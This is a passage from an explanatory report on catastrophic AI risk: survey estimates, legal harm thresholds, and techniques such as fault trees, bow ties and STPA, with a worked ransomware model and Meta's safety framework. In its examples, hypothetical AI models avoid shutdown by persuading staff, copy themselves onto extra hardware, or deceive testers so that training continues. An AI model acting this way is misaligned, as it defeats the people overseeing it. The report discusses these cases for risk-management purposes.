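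Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10 per cent for only five risks, but above 5 per cent for all 24. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With mitigations |
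|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) were the other two risks that stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations. Experts thought mitigations would reduce the risk from competition between developers much more than the risk from concentration of power. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often the best placed to benefit from it.

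Average severity is a poor way to rank catastrophic risks because it treats each step on the scale from 1 to 5 as equally large, although the step from severe to catastrophic can mean hundreds of thousands more deaths. AI misalignment, for example, had about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, well above that of false information, yet it is not in the top five by average severity.

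A 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe includes the chance of a $100 billion loss or a global loss of privacy, as well as a million deaths. The published figures don't separate these outcomes, so they don't show how likely the experts thought mass death was. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, perhaps financial loss because it is easy to count.

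The question also did not say that the losses had to come from a single event. A risk that already costs more than $10 billion a year will cost more than $50 billion over five years, over half the catastrophic level, even if nothing new happens. Experts who added up losses in this way would have given higher probabilities than those who imagined one disaster.

Adding up the 18 probabilities would also be wrong. If each risk had exactly a 10 per cent chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent, but it would be only 10 per cent if all 18 described the same disaster. The survey included no question about the combined probability, and some of the risks clearly overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

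### How far to trust the experts

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because few general forecasters know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. But specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and all rated their own subjects, which they may find especially worrying. Of the 826 people invited through the two channels the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey.

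Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. But one of them defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths rather than one million, and did not count a $100 billion loss. Some of the difference must come from the definitions, but nobody can tell how much until both groups answer the same question.

The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. They may also have imagined different policies as "pragmatic mitigations", because the researchers deliberately kept the description short. The count of 18 risks depends on where the researchers set the limits. They describe 10 per cent as a reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

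Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing American dam safety guidelines. The comparison is convincing for a million deaths, but less so for $100 billion in losses spread across the world economy, which would be bad but unlike the danger a dam poses to people living below it.

The survey is good evidence that people who study AI risks consider catastrophe a realistic possibility within five years, but much weaker evidence that the chance of catastrophe from any one risk is 20 per cent rather than 5 per cent.

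### Lines in the law

American state laws set the line far lower. California's SB 53, for example, sets it at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to such harm in a single incident. The definition sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for probability.

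The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version of the bill that set the threshold for deaths at more than 100 people. The final law lowered it to more than 50 and kept the $1 billion threshold.

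New York made almost the same change. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 set the threshold at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages. A March 2026 amendment adopted California's definition, including the three types of conduct. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

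Illinois followed in July 2026 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical, and which also takes effect in January 2027. These thresholds may not last, because a draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In October 2026, American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed all three states' laws as enacted.

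The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" rather than a catastrophe. Article 3(49) covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes: a single death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

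The European definition determines which events companies must report, so it is closer to California's definition of a "critical safety incident" than to its definition of catastrophic risk. Critical safety incidents include any death or injury that results from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from a loss of control over the model. Developers must report such incidents to the state within 15 days in California, and within 72 hours under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A law can therefore set a low threshold for reporting and a high one for planning, and so can a company.

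### Classifying the blackout

The invented winter blackout killed 60 people and cost $2 billion. It gets a different result from each definition.

| Definition | 60 deaths | $2 billion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's scale | Substantial | Severe | Severe |
| California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Above the line | Above the line if more than half is property damage | Not a catastrophic risk, because the scheduler did none of the listed things |
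| EU AI Act | Enough | Probably enough if much of it is property damage | Serious incident |

On MIT's scale, the $2 billion cost determines the rating. Sixty deaths rate only as "substantial", and it would take about 100 to match the rating for the cost. The grid failure could be "substantial" or "severe", depending on whether the rater considers it a regional "disruption" or a regional "collapse".

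Under the state laws, the amount of harm hardly matters here because the cause doesn't qualify. Even if the scheduler were built on one of the most advanced models, it helped nobody make a weapon and did not evade anyone's control. Underestimating the demand for electricity is not murder, assault, extortion or theft, and the engineers on duty could have overridden the scheduler. The same blackout would count if an AI model had caused it by attacking the grid without human oversight. The state definitions are therefore only partly harm-first, since they require both a minimum amount of harm and a particular kind of cause.

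Under the EU AI Act, the deaths alone would make the blackout a serious incident. The disruption to the grid might not, because it would have to be irreversible as well as serious, and engineers can usually restore power.

### Harms that never cross the line

A threshold applied to each incident separately can miss a very large harm that builds up over many small incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure with eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They applied it to ten cases and compared its design with the EU's and California's rules for reporting incidents.

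Their procedure worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. It was harder to apply to gradual harms, which build up from many incidents that each fall far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images of people an hour, each of which might count as a minor or substantial harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

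Even when Gomez and colleagues grouped related events, neither case reached the severe level in any one category of harm. Both were at level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine levels across categories. The researchers escalated both cases anyway, which suggests they relied on their own judgement where the scale was inadequate.

They recommend borrowing from financial regulation. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes financial companies count together computer failures with the same root cause. Its criteria include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and costs above €100,000. For harms that never stop, they suggest that regulators watch for an abnormal rise in the rate, as banks do with fraud. This would help with catastrophes that build up slowly, although people would first have to agree on what to count.

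Most of the rules also apply only after harm has occurred, so they are of little use against irreversible harm. One exception, in California, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### How many dollars to a death?

A threshold that pairs a number of deaths with a sum of money implies a dollar value for each death. California's threshold treats 50 people and $1 billion as equally sufficient, which implies $20 million a person. The survey's threshold pairs 1 million deaths with $100 billion, or only $100,000 a death.

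| Line | People | Money | Implied rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's scale, start of "substantial" | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| MIT's scale, start of "severe" | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| MIT's scale, start of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Original RAISE Act | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |

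The state laws apply their implied rate of dollars per person to serious injuries as well as deaths. Legislators in California and New York doubled that rate, intentionally or not, when they halved the number of people and kept the dollar amount the same.

MIT's scale doesn't equate deaths with money at a consistent rate. Its lower levels imply $1 million per death, but the catastrophic level would have to start at $1 trillion to match that. The researchers first tried a threshold of $10 billion, which would have implied $10,000 per death, so raising it made the scale more consistent.

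None of the drafters states an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, so it would be unfair to say they value a life at $100,000. Mylius explicitly does not claim that the same level means the same amount of harm in different categories. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge the problem, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. A threshold can also work without an exchange rate, just as a fire alarm can respond to either smoke or heat without anyone deciding how much smoke is as bad as a certain temperature.

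The exchange rate between deaths and dollars matters when someone uses the levels to compare risks. Suppose a company can prevent only one of two events: an accident that would kill 50,000 people or a financial crash that would cost $100 billion. On MIT's scale, the accident is severe and the crash is catastrophic, so the company would prevent the crash. At California's rate, 50,000 deaths are equivalent to $1 trillion, so the accident is ten times worse. Experts in the survey had to make this kind of comparison because they were told to use the highest level across all ten categories, even though the levels in different categories were never meant to be equivalent.

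### Can deaths, money and infrastructure share a scale?

An either-or rule, which doesn't compare different harms, can also exclude an incident that most people would consider worse than one it includes. An incident that kills 49 people and destroys $900 million of property is below both of California's limits, while one that seriously injures 51 people and destroys nothing is above the casualty limit. Adding the harms together would solve this, but it requires putting a dollar value on casualties. At $20 million a person, the 49 deaths and the property damage come to $1.88 billion, nearly twice the limit for property damage.

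The result then depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to each death. At $20 million a death, the blackout's sixty deaths add $1.2 billion to the $2 billion in losses, more than a third of the total. At $100,000 a death, they add only $6 million, which rounding the total to the nearest $100 million would remove.

Damage to infrastructure is harder to add to the total because most of infrastructure's value lies in what it does for people. People died in the blackout because the heating and ventilators stopped, and the $2 billion includes what businesses lost while they had no power. An analyst who put a separate dollar value on the grid failure and added it to the deaths and financial losses would count much of the same damage twice.

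Financial losses can also be counted twice. MIT's scale has separate columns for property damage and financial loss, with the same dollar limits, and a burnt-out substation could go in both. The state laws avoid one kind of double counting by excluding falls in the value of shares. When a factory burns down, its owner's shares usually fall, and part of that fall reflects the loss of the factory. But the exclusion also leaves out stock market crashes in which nothing physical is damaged, which is an odd omission for anyone worried about AI and the financial system.

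MIT's rule of using the highest level avoids double counting within a single rating because it doesn't add levels together, but it gives a disaster that is severe in six ways the same rating as one that is severe in only one. The tracker, by contrast, counts an incident in every category it affects, so the category totals add up to more than the number of incidents.

A company could avoid most of these difficulties by recording each harm in its own unit and setting a separate threshold for each. Deaths and money are straightforward. For infrastructure, the number of people cut off multiplied by the number of days would be more useful than the size of the area. If the blackout left four million people without power for three days, the loss was 12 million person-days of electricity. That figure includes some harm that deaths and dollars leave out, such as three days of cold and fear for people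 who survived and lost no money. The company would need an exchange rate between harms only when it had to choose which one to prevent, and it should then publish the rate so that others can disagree with it.

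## How does an analyst work back from a harm to its causes?

A severity threshold sets how large a harm the analyst starts from. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, starts from such a threshold. According to the summary in *Threat Modeling*, a list of reports from the Centre for the Governance of AI, an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week to count as catastrophic. That is 700 million person-days without electricity, nearly 60 times the loss in the invented winter blackout and about ten thousand times the disruption any cyberattack on a grid has caused. A fault confined to one small utility could not do that much damage.

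Koessler and Schuett review three techniques for tracing a harm back to its causes: the fishbone diagram, the bow tie and system-theoretic process analysis. They considered a fourth, the fault tree, too simple to give deep insight into catastrophic risks on its own. The fault tree is still worth learning because it shows most clearly how causes combine.

### The fishbone diagram

To make a fishbone diagram, a team writes the unwanted outcome at the head of a fish and draws a bone for each broad category of cause. Common categories in industry are machinery, manpower, milieu (the environment), methods, management and money. For each bone, the team asks "why?" or "how might that occur?", then asks the same about each answer until the answers stop being useful. Finally, it checks the diagram for gaps and discusses which causes matter most. In an aviation example that Koessler and Schuett cite,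 the outcome at the head is a failed tyre. One cause under machinery is mismatched tyres, perhaps because someone replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

For the winter blackout, the machinery bone would lead from too little reserve capacity back to a low demand forecast, and from there to training data from mild winters. The manpower bone would lead from engineers who did not override the scheduler back to a short-staffed night shift. The shift was short-staffed because of cost-cutting, which belongs under money, so a cause on one bone can have its own cause on another.

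Before testing a model that can act on its own, an AI company could draw the same diagram with "the model avoids being shut down" at the head. The team might write "the model persuades someone to leave it running" on the bone for researchers, and "nobody is watching during shift changes" on the bone for the test procedure.

In the original version of the method, engineers working on product quality drew the steps of making the product as the bones, in order from left to right. A company with a life-cycle taxonomy can therefore use the life-cycle stages as the bones and a harm from its harm-first taxonomy as the head.

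A fishbone diagram is quick to make, and a team using its categories is less likely to miss causes than one that only brainstorms. But it often only arranges what people already know, and it doesn't show whether one cause is enough to cause the harm or several have to occur together.

### The fault tree

A fault tree shows how causes combine to produce a harm. The analyst puts the unwanted outcome, called the top event, at the top and connects it to its causes through gates. Under an AND gate, the outcome occurs only if all the causes do, while under an OR gate any one of them is enough. Each cause can have a gate and causes of its own.

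If the causes are independent, meaning that one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the probabilities are:

- **AND gate:** p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- **OR gate:** 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The second formula works out the chance that none of the causes occurs and subtracts it from one.

Suppose there is a winter with a severe cold spell in which a large power station fails. The region goes dark only if the AI scheduler has produced an unsafe schedule, the engineers miss the error, and the protection equipment fails to contain the shortage. With invented probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.05, the AND gate gives:

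0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005

This is one blackout in 20,000 such winters.

The analyst can extend the tree downward by adding causes of the unsafe schedule. If it can come from a poor demand forecast (0.006) or corrupted weather data (0.004), an OR gate gives 1 − 0.994 × 0.996, which is almost exactly the 0.01 above. The analyst can also add other routes to the same harm. If attackers have a 0.0001 chance of blacking out the region in the same winter without touching the scheduler, the total rises to about 0.00015. Two-thirds of the risk would then come from the attackers, and even a perfect scheduler would not reduce that part.

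An OR gate assumes that every cause has a chance to occur. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) adds a "choice" gate for attackers who can try only one of several methods. If two ways into a network each work independently 30 per cent of the time, an attacker who can try both gets in 51 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for one who has to pick.

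### Safeguards that fail together

The figure of 0.00005 is only right if the three failures are independent. Suppose the engineers check each schedule against a demand forecast from the same AI that produced it. When the AI underestimates demand, the schedule and the forecast agree, so the engineers miss 0.8 of the errors instead of 0.1:

0.01 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.0004

The blackout is now eight times as likely, with a probability of 0.0004, or one in 2,500 such winters, although the scheduler makes no more mistakes. If the protection equipment's settings also came from that forecast, and the equipment failed half the time as a result, the probability would be 0.004. In the worst case, one error defeats every safeguard and the probability is 0.01, the same as with no safeguards.

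The general rule for an AND gate is to multiply the probability of the first failure by the probability of the second *given the first*, then by that of the third given both. Murray and colleagues use a version of this rule for the steps of a cyberattack. The first calculation was wrong because it used the engineers' miss rate for errors in general instead of their miss rate for this AI's errors.

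It also affects what the grid company should fix. Halving the scheduler's error rate would halve the risk, while giving the engineers a separate forecast would cut it to an eighth.

Adding a second AI as the checker may not help much. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasons why AI agents in the same organisation can fail together. Agents built on similar models tend to share weaknesses, which the researchers call monoculture collapse. Agents can also reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

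Shared causes matter even more for catastrophes, because they can turn a local failure into a widespread one. Suppose two regions each have a 0.0004 chance of a blackout in a given winter. If their failures are independent, the chance that both have one that winter is 0.0004 × 0.0004, or about one in six million. If both regions run the same scheduler and it always errs in both at once, the chance is a hundred times higher, at 0.01 × (0.8 × 0.05)², or one in 62,500, even though the regions have separate engineers and equipment.

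### The bow tie

A bow tie diagram has the unwanted event at its centre, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. Between each cause and the event, the team writes the barriers that should prevent it. Between the event and each consequence, it writes the barriers that should limit the damage.

| Part of the diagram | The winter blackout |
|---|---|
| Causes | An unsafe schedule; an attack on the control system |
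| Preventive barriers | Engineers with their own forecast; a control network cut off from the internet |
| Event | The region loses power |
| Reactive barriers | Backup power for hospitals; heated shelters |
| Consequences | Sixty deaths; $2 billion in losses |

More detailed versions also include whatever could weaken a barrier, such as staff cuts, and the routine work that maintains it, such as inspections and training.

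An analyst who starts from the harm reads the diagram from right to left and so reaches the reactive barriers first. A fault tree for the blackout would leave those barriers out because it stops at the loss of power.

Koessler and Schuett apply the bow tie to an AI model that copies itself during or just after training. One cause is that the model persuades a person to give it access to more hardware. Preventive barriers include physical isolation and a rule that several people must approve access. One possible consequence is that nobody knows whether they have found all the copies. Reactive barriers include automatic searches for copies. A company would have to keep some bow tie diagrams secret, because they could help an attacker.

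The diagram's main weakness is that each cause has its own line. If hospitals used the grid company's forecast to decide how much generator fuel to store, one bad forecast could defeat barriers on both sides of the diagram, and no line would connect those barriers.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control, so it also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. For the blackout, the steps might go like this:

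1. **Losses.** The team lists what it wants to avoid: deaths and financial losses.
2. **Hazardous states.** It describes conditions of the system that could lead to those losses, such as having too little reserve to cope if the largest power station fails. Reversing this gives a safety constraint: the reserve must always cover the largest station.
3. **Control structure.** It draws who or what controls each process, and what feedback they receive. The scheduler controls the power stations, and the engineers can override the scheduler. Both rely on readings and forecasts of demand.
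4. **Unsafe control actions.** It looks for actions that could lead to a hazardous state.
5. **Scenarios.** It works out why a person or machine might take each of those actions.

The fourth step has a standard set of prompts, which makes it more systematic than repeatedly asking "why?".

| How control can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes a necessary action | The engineers don't order more reserve as demand climbs |
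| An action is wrong in its context | The scheduler sends a station for maintenance during the cold spell |
| An action comes at the wrong time | The engineers call up a station too late for it to start |
| An action lasts too long or stops too soon | The scheduler releases the extra reserve before the cold spell ends |

In one scenario for the first example, the engineers' screens display the scheduler's own forecast, so the reserve looks adequate. This can happen without any malfunction or carelessness. Because STPA requires the team to write down where each controller gets its information, the team finds the shared cause that was missing from the fault tree. Koessler and Schuett cite a similar example from aviation, in which wheel-speed signals can briefly drop to zero during anti-skid braking, giving two controllers false information at once.

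For an AI company about to train a very capable model, the loss might be the model escaping human control. The controllers would be engineers, managers and automated systems, and their feedback would include tests during training. An unsafe control action would be letting training continue when it should stop, which might happen if the model had deceived the people running the tests.

The inventors of STPA say it finds more causes than other techniques, but other specialists think it may find different causes rather than more of them. It is also slow to learn and apply. Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with a bow tie and using STPA for the complex parts, which seems sensible.

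### AI's share of the loss

Power grids failed long before anyone used AI to run them, so counting all the damage from a blackout overstates the risk that AI adds. That added risk is the expected loss with AI minus the expected loss without it, where expected loss is probability times damage.

Suppose human planners produced unsafe schedules twice as often as the AI, and everything else was the same. If we count only the $2 billion in losses, the comparison between them depends on how the engineers check the AI.

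| Who makes the schedule | Chance of a blackout | Expected loss | Change due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human planners | 0.0001 | $200,000 | – |
| AI, with an independent check | 0.00005 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| AI, with a check that relies on the same AI | 0.0004 | $800,000 | +$600,000 |

The same scheduler makes the grid safer in one case and more dangerous in the other.

When AI could contribute to harm in several ways, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds up the differences:

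AI's contribution = sum over all pathways of (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

The expected harm from each cyberattack pathway is the number of attacks, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the damage per successful attack. AI can raise any of these three factors.

The baseline also affects how serious an increase is. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) points out that an analyst must know how much damage cybercrime does today to judge whether a 10 per cent rise should trigger safeguards. If cybercrime costs $300 billion a year, a 10 per cent rise is $30 billion.

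### A worked example from ransomware

Murray and colleagues, many of them at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, built nine models of this kind for cyberattacks. In one, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt what is left and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated the yearly damage such gangs would do without significant help from AI.

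| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million |

Multiplying these gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in damage a year. The 6.4 per cent comes from a long AND gate, since the gang has to complete every step of the attack. The steps include gaining an administrator's powers (70 per cent), moving through the network (65 per cent) and encrypting the data (80 per cent).

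Recovery accounts for about $650,000 of the damage per attack and ransom for only $165,000, because about 70 per cent of victims don't pay. An analyst who started from the criminals' income would therefore miss most of the harm.

To add AI, the researchers asked how each factor would change if the gangs had a model that could complete particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for this scenario. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. They then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from the experts' ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The simulated experts' answers gave these yearly losses for the ransomware scenario:

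| AI available to the gangs | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models in October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that can do every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Subtracting $102 million from $103 million doesn't show how much AI added, because the first figure is a product of best guesses and the second is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average. Murray and colleagues compared averages instead, and found that the best models of the time increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios.

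The wide ranges represent the experts' uncertainty about each value, not how much the value varies in reality, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method in full. So the $1.7 billion is a high estimate of the average yearly loss, and the loss in a single bad year could be larger.

The human experts expected AI to increase losses far more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons over ten times as much. Estimated losses fell in two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. AI models have also improved a great deal since October 2025, so the first row of the table is out of date.

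Another estimate concerns computer worms, programs that spread by themselves and can destroy data. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026, estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite-level exploits, the added damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. In a 2025 pilot survey, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm doing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed this ability was widely available. GovAI stresses that the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary. The damage estimate also assumes that AI gives attackers this ability, so a company would still have to test whether its model does.

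### Where working backward breaks down

Many disasters involve feedback loops, which a fault tree cannot represent. If the scheduler performs well for years, the grid company may cut its night staff. The company would then rely more on the scheduler and have fewer people to notice when it fails. A fault tree can include the reduced staff, but not the fact that the scheduler's success caused the reduction. Causal maps, in which a team draws arrows between events in any direction, can represent such loops, but they usually don't include probabilities.

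Feedback loops can also distort risk estimates. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's post about its method on the forum LessWrong, objected that attacks would increase sharply if they became very profitable, and that defenders would spend more as their losses grew. The SaferAI researchers agreed that treating the main factors as fixed and independent was probably the biggest drawback of their models.

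The commenter also doubted that breaking a risk into parts was better than asking experts to estimate the total. The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a total doesn't show where the risk comes from. Their first point is weaker than it seems, because experts can agree on every part while the structure that joins the parts is wrong. The second is more convincing, since a company can't choose a safeguard from a total alone. The researchers would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to find where the detailed models are unrealistic.

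An analyst can keep asking "why?" indefinitely. The scheduler failed because its data came from mild winters. That may be because the developer bought the cheapest data, which may be because the grid company chose the lowest bid, and so on back to energy prices and elections. Koessler and Schuett advise stopping when the answers are no longer useful, which leaves the decision to the team. STPA sets a firmer limit by having the team draw a boundary around the parts of the system it has some control over. But this boundary can also exclude causes. A developer's analysis may stop at the training data and miss the cost pressure that a regulator's would include.

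New kinds of attack are even harder to analyze. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers sabotaging a uranium plant, which doesn't happen today, so the baseline number of attacks is zero. The increase in expected loss due to AI is therefore the entire expected loss with AI, but the analyst has no record of past attacks from which to estimate it. The tree also omits any attack that nobody has imagined.

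Building the model can be useful even without reliable numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that the work clarifies assumptions and exposes missing evidence and bottlenecks in the path to harm. This is a good reason to draw the tree before estimating probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) observes that the two tasks are often separate, with some researchers developing scenarios and others estimating risks.

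### Working forward from a hazard

An analyst can look for missing branches by working forward from causes to harms. Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces six catastrophic risks in this direction, from a hazard through an event to its consequences, and compares each with a historical precedent.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Precedent |
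|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model with relevant abilities | Someone releases a harmful agent | Mass injury and death | The 2001 anthrax attacks in the US |
| Cyber offence | A model that is good at hacking | A cyberattack | Damage to critical infrastructure, disrupted supply chains, international conflict | Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges |
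| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes bioweapons and drones | Human extinction | The 1973 military coup in Chile |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general abilities | AI replaces human labour | People lose their autonomy | The 2010 Flash Crash |
| Environmental risk | Energy-hungry data centres | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm | Damage to the ozone layer |
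| Geopolitical risk | Unstable relations between countries | Almost any trigger | War | The Cold War |

The pathways help show where people could intervene. For a sudden loss of control, Chin places most safeguards early, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. For a gradual loss, the hazard is useful AI that people want, so most safeguards have to come later, such as ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

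Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, some of which come from earlier taxonomies. The table applies them to the winter blackout.

| Dimension | Options | The blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | The AI does something harmful well, or fails at something useful | Failure |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Both |
| Polarity | One AI agent or several interacting | One |
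| Linearity | A simple chain, or one with feedback and cascades | Non-linear, because the shortage spreads |
| Reach | Harm to those involved, or to outsiders as well | Outsiders as well |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | Direct |

An analyst can use the dimensions to choose a method of analysis. For non-linear risks, Chin recommends techniques such as STPA, while traditional techniques may be enough for simple causal chains. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Chin puts biological weapons among the risks whose harm falls mostly on those involved, although most victims of a pandemic would have no connection to the attacker or the AI.

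Each pathway is one example of how a risk could unfold, and Chin assigns no probabilities. The sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. The six risks are a selection of commonly discussed ones, and the listed consequences leave out financial collapse, which someone working from a list of harms would probably include.

An analyst can combine the two directions by following each forward pathway until it reaches an event already in a fault tree. The cyber pathway joins the blackout's tree at the attack on the control system, where the analyst can estimate how much AI raises the probability of that attack. If a pathway leads to a serious harm without reaching an event in any tree, a branch is missing.

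## Do AI companies and regulators start from catastrophic harm?

AI companies and regulators usually start from catastrophic harm when choosing which dangers to prepare for, but companies decide whether to release a model by looking at what it can do. Meta has come closest to Koessler and Schuett's suggestion of listing harms and working back to their causes, but even its list mostly consisted of events a step or two before anyone gets hurt.

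Companies explain these choices in safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they test their most advanced models for and what they will do if the results are bad. Several companies wrote theirs after signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists a framework from each of its members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

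### Meta's path from outcome to decision

In its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) called its approach "outcomes-led". The company listed six catastrophic outcomes, including a cyberattack on a large company. It then described threat scenarios that might be enough to cause each one, and the abilities a model would need to carry out those scenarios.

| Stage | Meta's answer in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Software breaks into a large, well-protected company network from start to finish without human help |
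| Threat scenario | An attacker automates the whole operation, perhaps to demand a ransom or steal trade secrets, much faster or more cheaply than by paying criminals |
| Ability needed | The model reliably solves complex hacking challenges as well as a professional |
| First test | Does the model have this ability? If not, training continues |
| Second test | Would the model make the scenario possible, or at least much easier? |

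The decision depended on the second test. The risk was critical if the model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning the scenario would not happen without it, and Meta could not reduce the risk. In that case, Meta would stop developing the model. If the model gave attackers significant help but did not enable a whole scenario, the risk was high and Meta would not release it. Otherwise the risk was moderate and Meta could release it.

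After a critical rating, Meta would also look for other obstacles that would make attackers fail. If it found one, it would write a new scenario around that obstacle and rate the model again, possibly at a lower level. This follows from treating a catastrophe as the output of an AND gate, where every step has to succeed. The procedure also gives a company that wants to continue a reason to keep looking for obstacles.

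The word "uniquely" caused a second problem. If an attack has five independent steps and criminals complete each one 60 per cent of the time, they succeed in about 8 per cent of attacks (0.6⁵). If a model raises the success rate of each step to 75 per cent, they succeed in about 24 per cent. The model roughly triples their success rate without enabling anything that was impossible before, so Meta would probably have rated it high, but not critical.

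Meta gave two main reasons for starting from outcomes. First, the abilities of AI models change faster than the outcomes people want to prevent. Second, many abilities also have good uses, so a company that reacts to an ability alone may restrict a model that couldn't do much damage.

Only one of the six outcomes, "widespread economic damage" from large-scale scams, is itself a harm in the sense used so far. If a break-in stops before the attacker copies or encrypts anything, for example, the company has lost very little. All three chemical and biological outcomes concern people developing or obtaining weapons, which is a risk source until someone uses the weapons.

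Meta also limited the list to outcomes that met four criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can describe a path to the outcome and simulate at least part of it.
- **Catastrophic:** the effects are large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can already produce the outcome at that scale or cost, or with that little skill, using existing tools.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the effects at once, or have no feasible way to undo them.

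Only the second and fourth concern the harm itself. The invented winter blackout would probably fail the third, because power grids already fail without AI. The fourth leaves out damage that builds slowly and that people could partly repair, such as a loss of skills. These limits help Meta focus on what its models might add, but they don't produce a list of the worst things AI could do.

### What Meta changed in 2026

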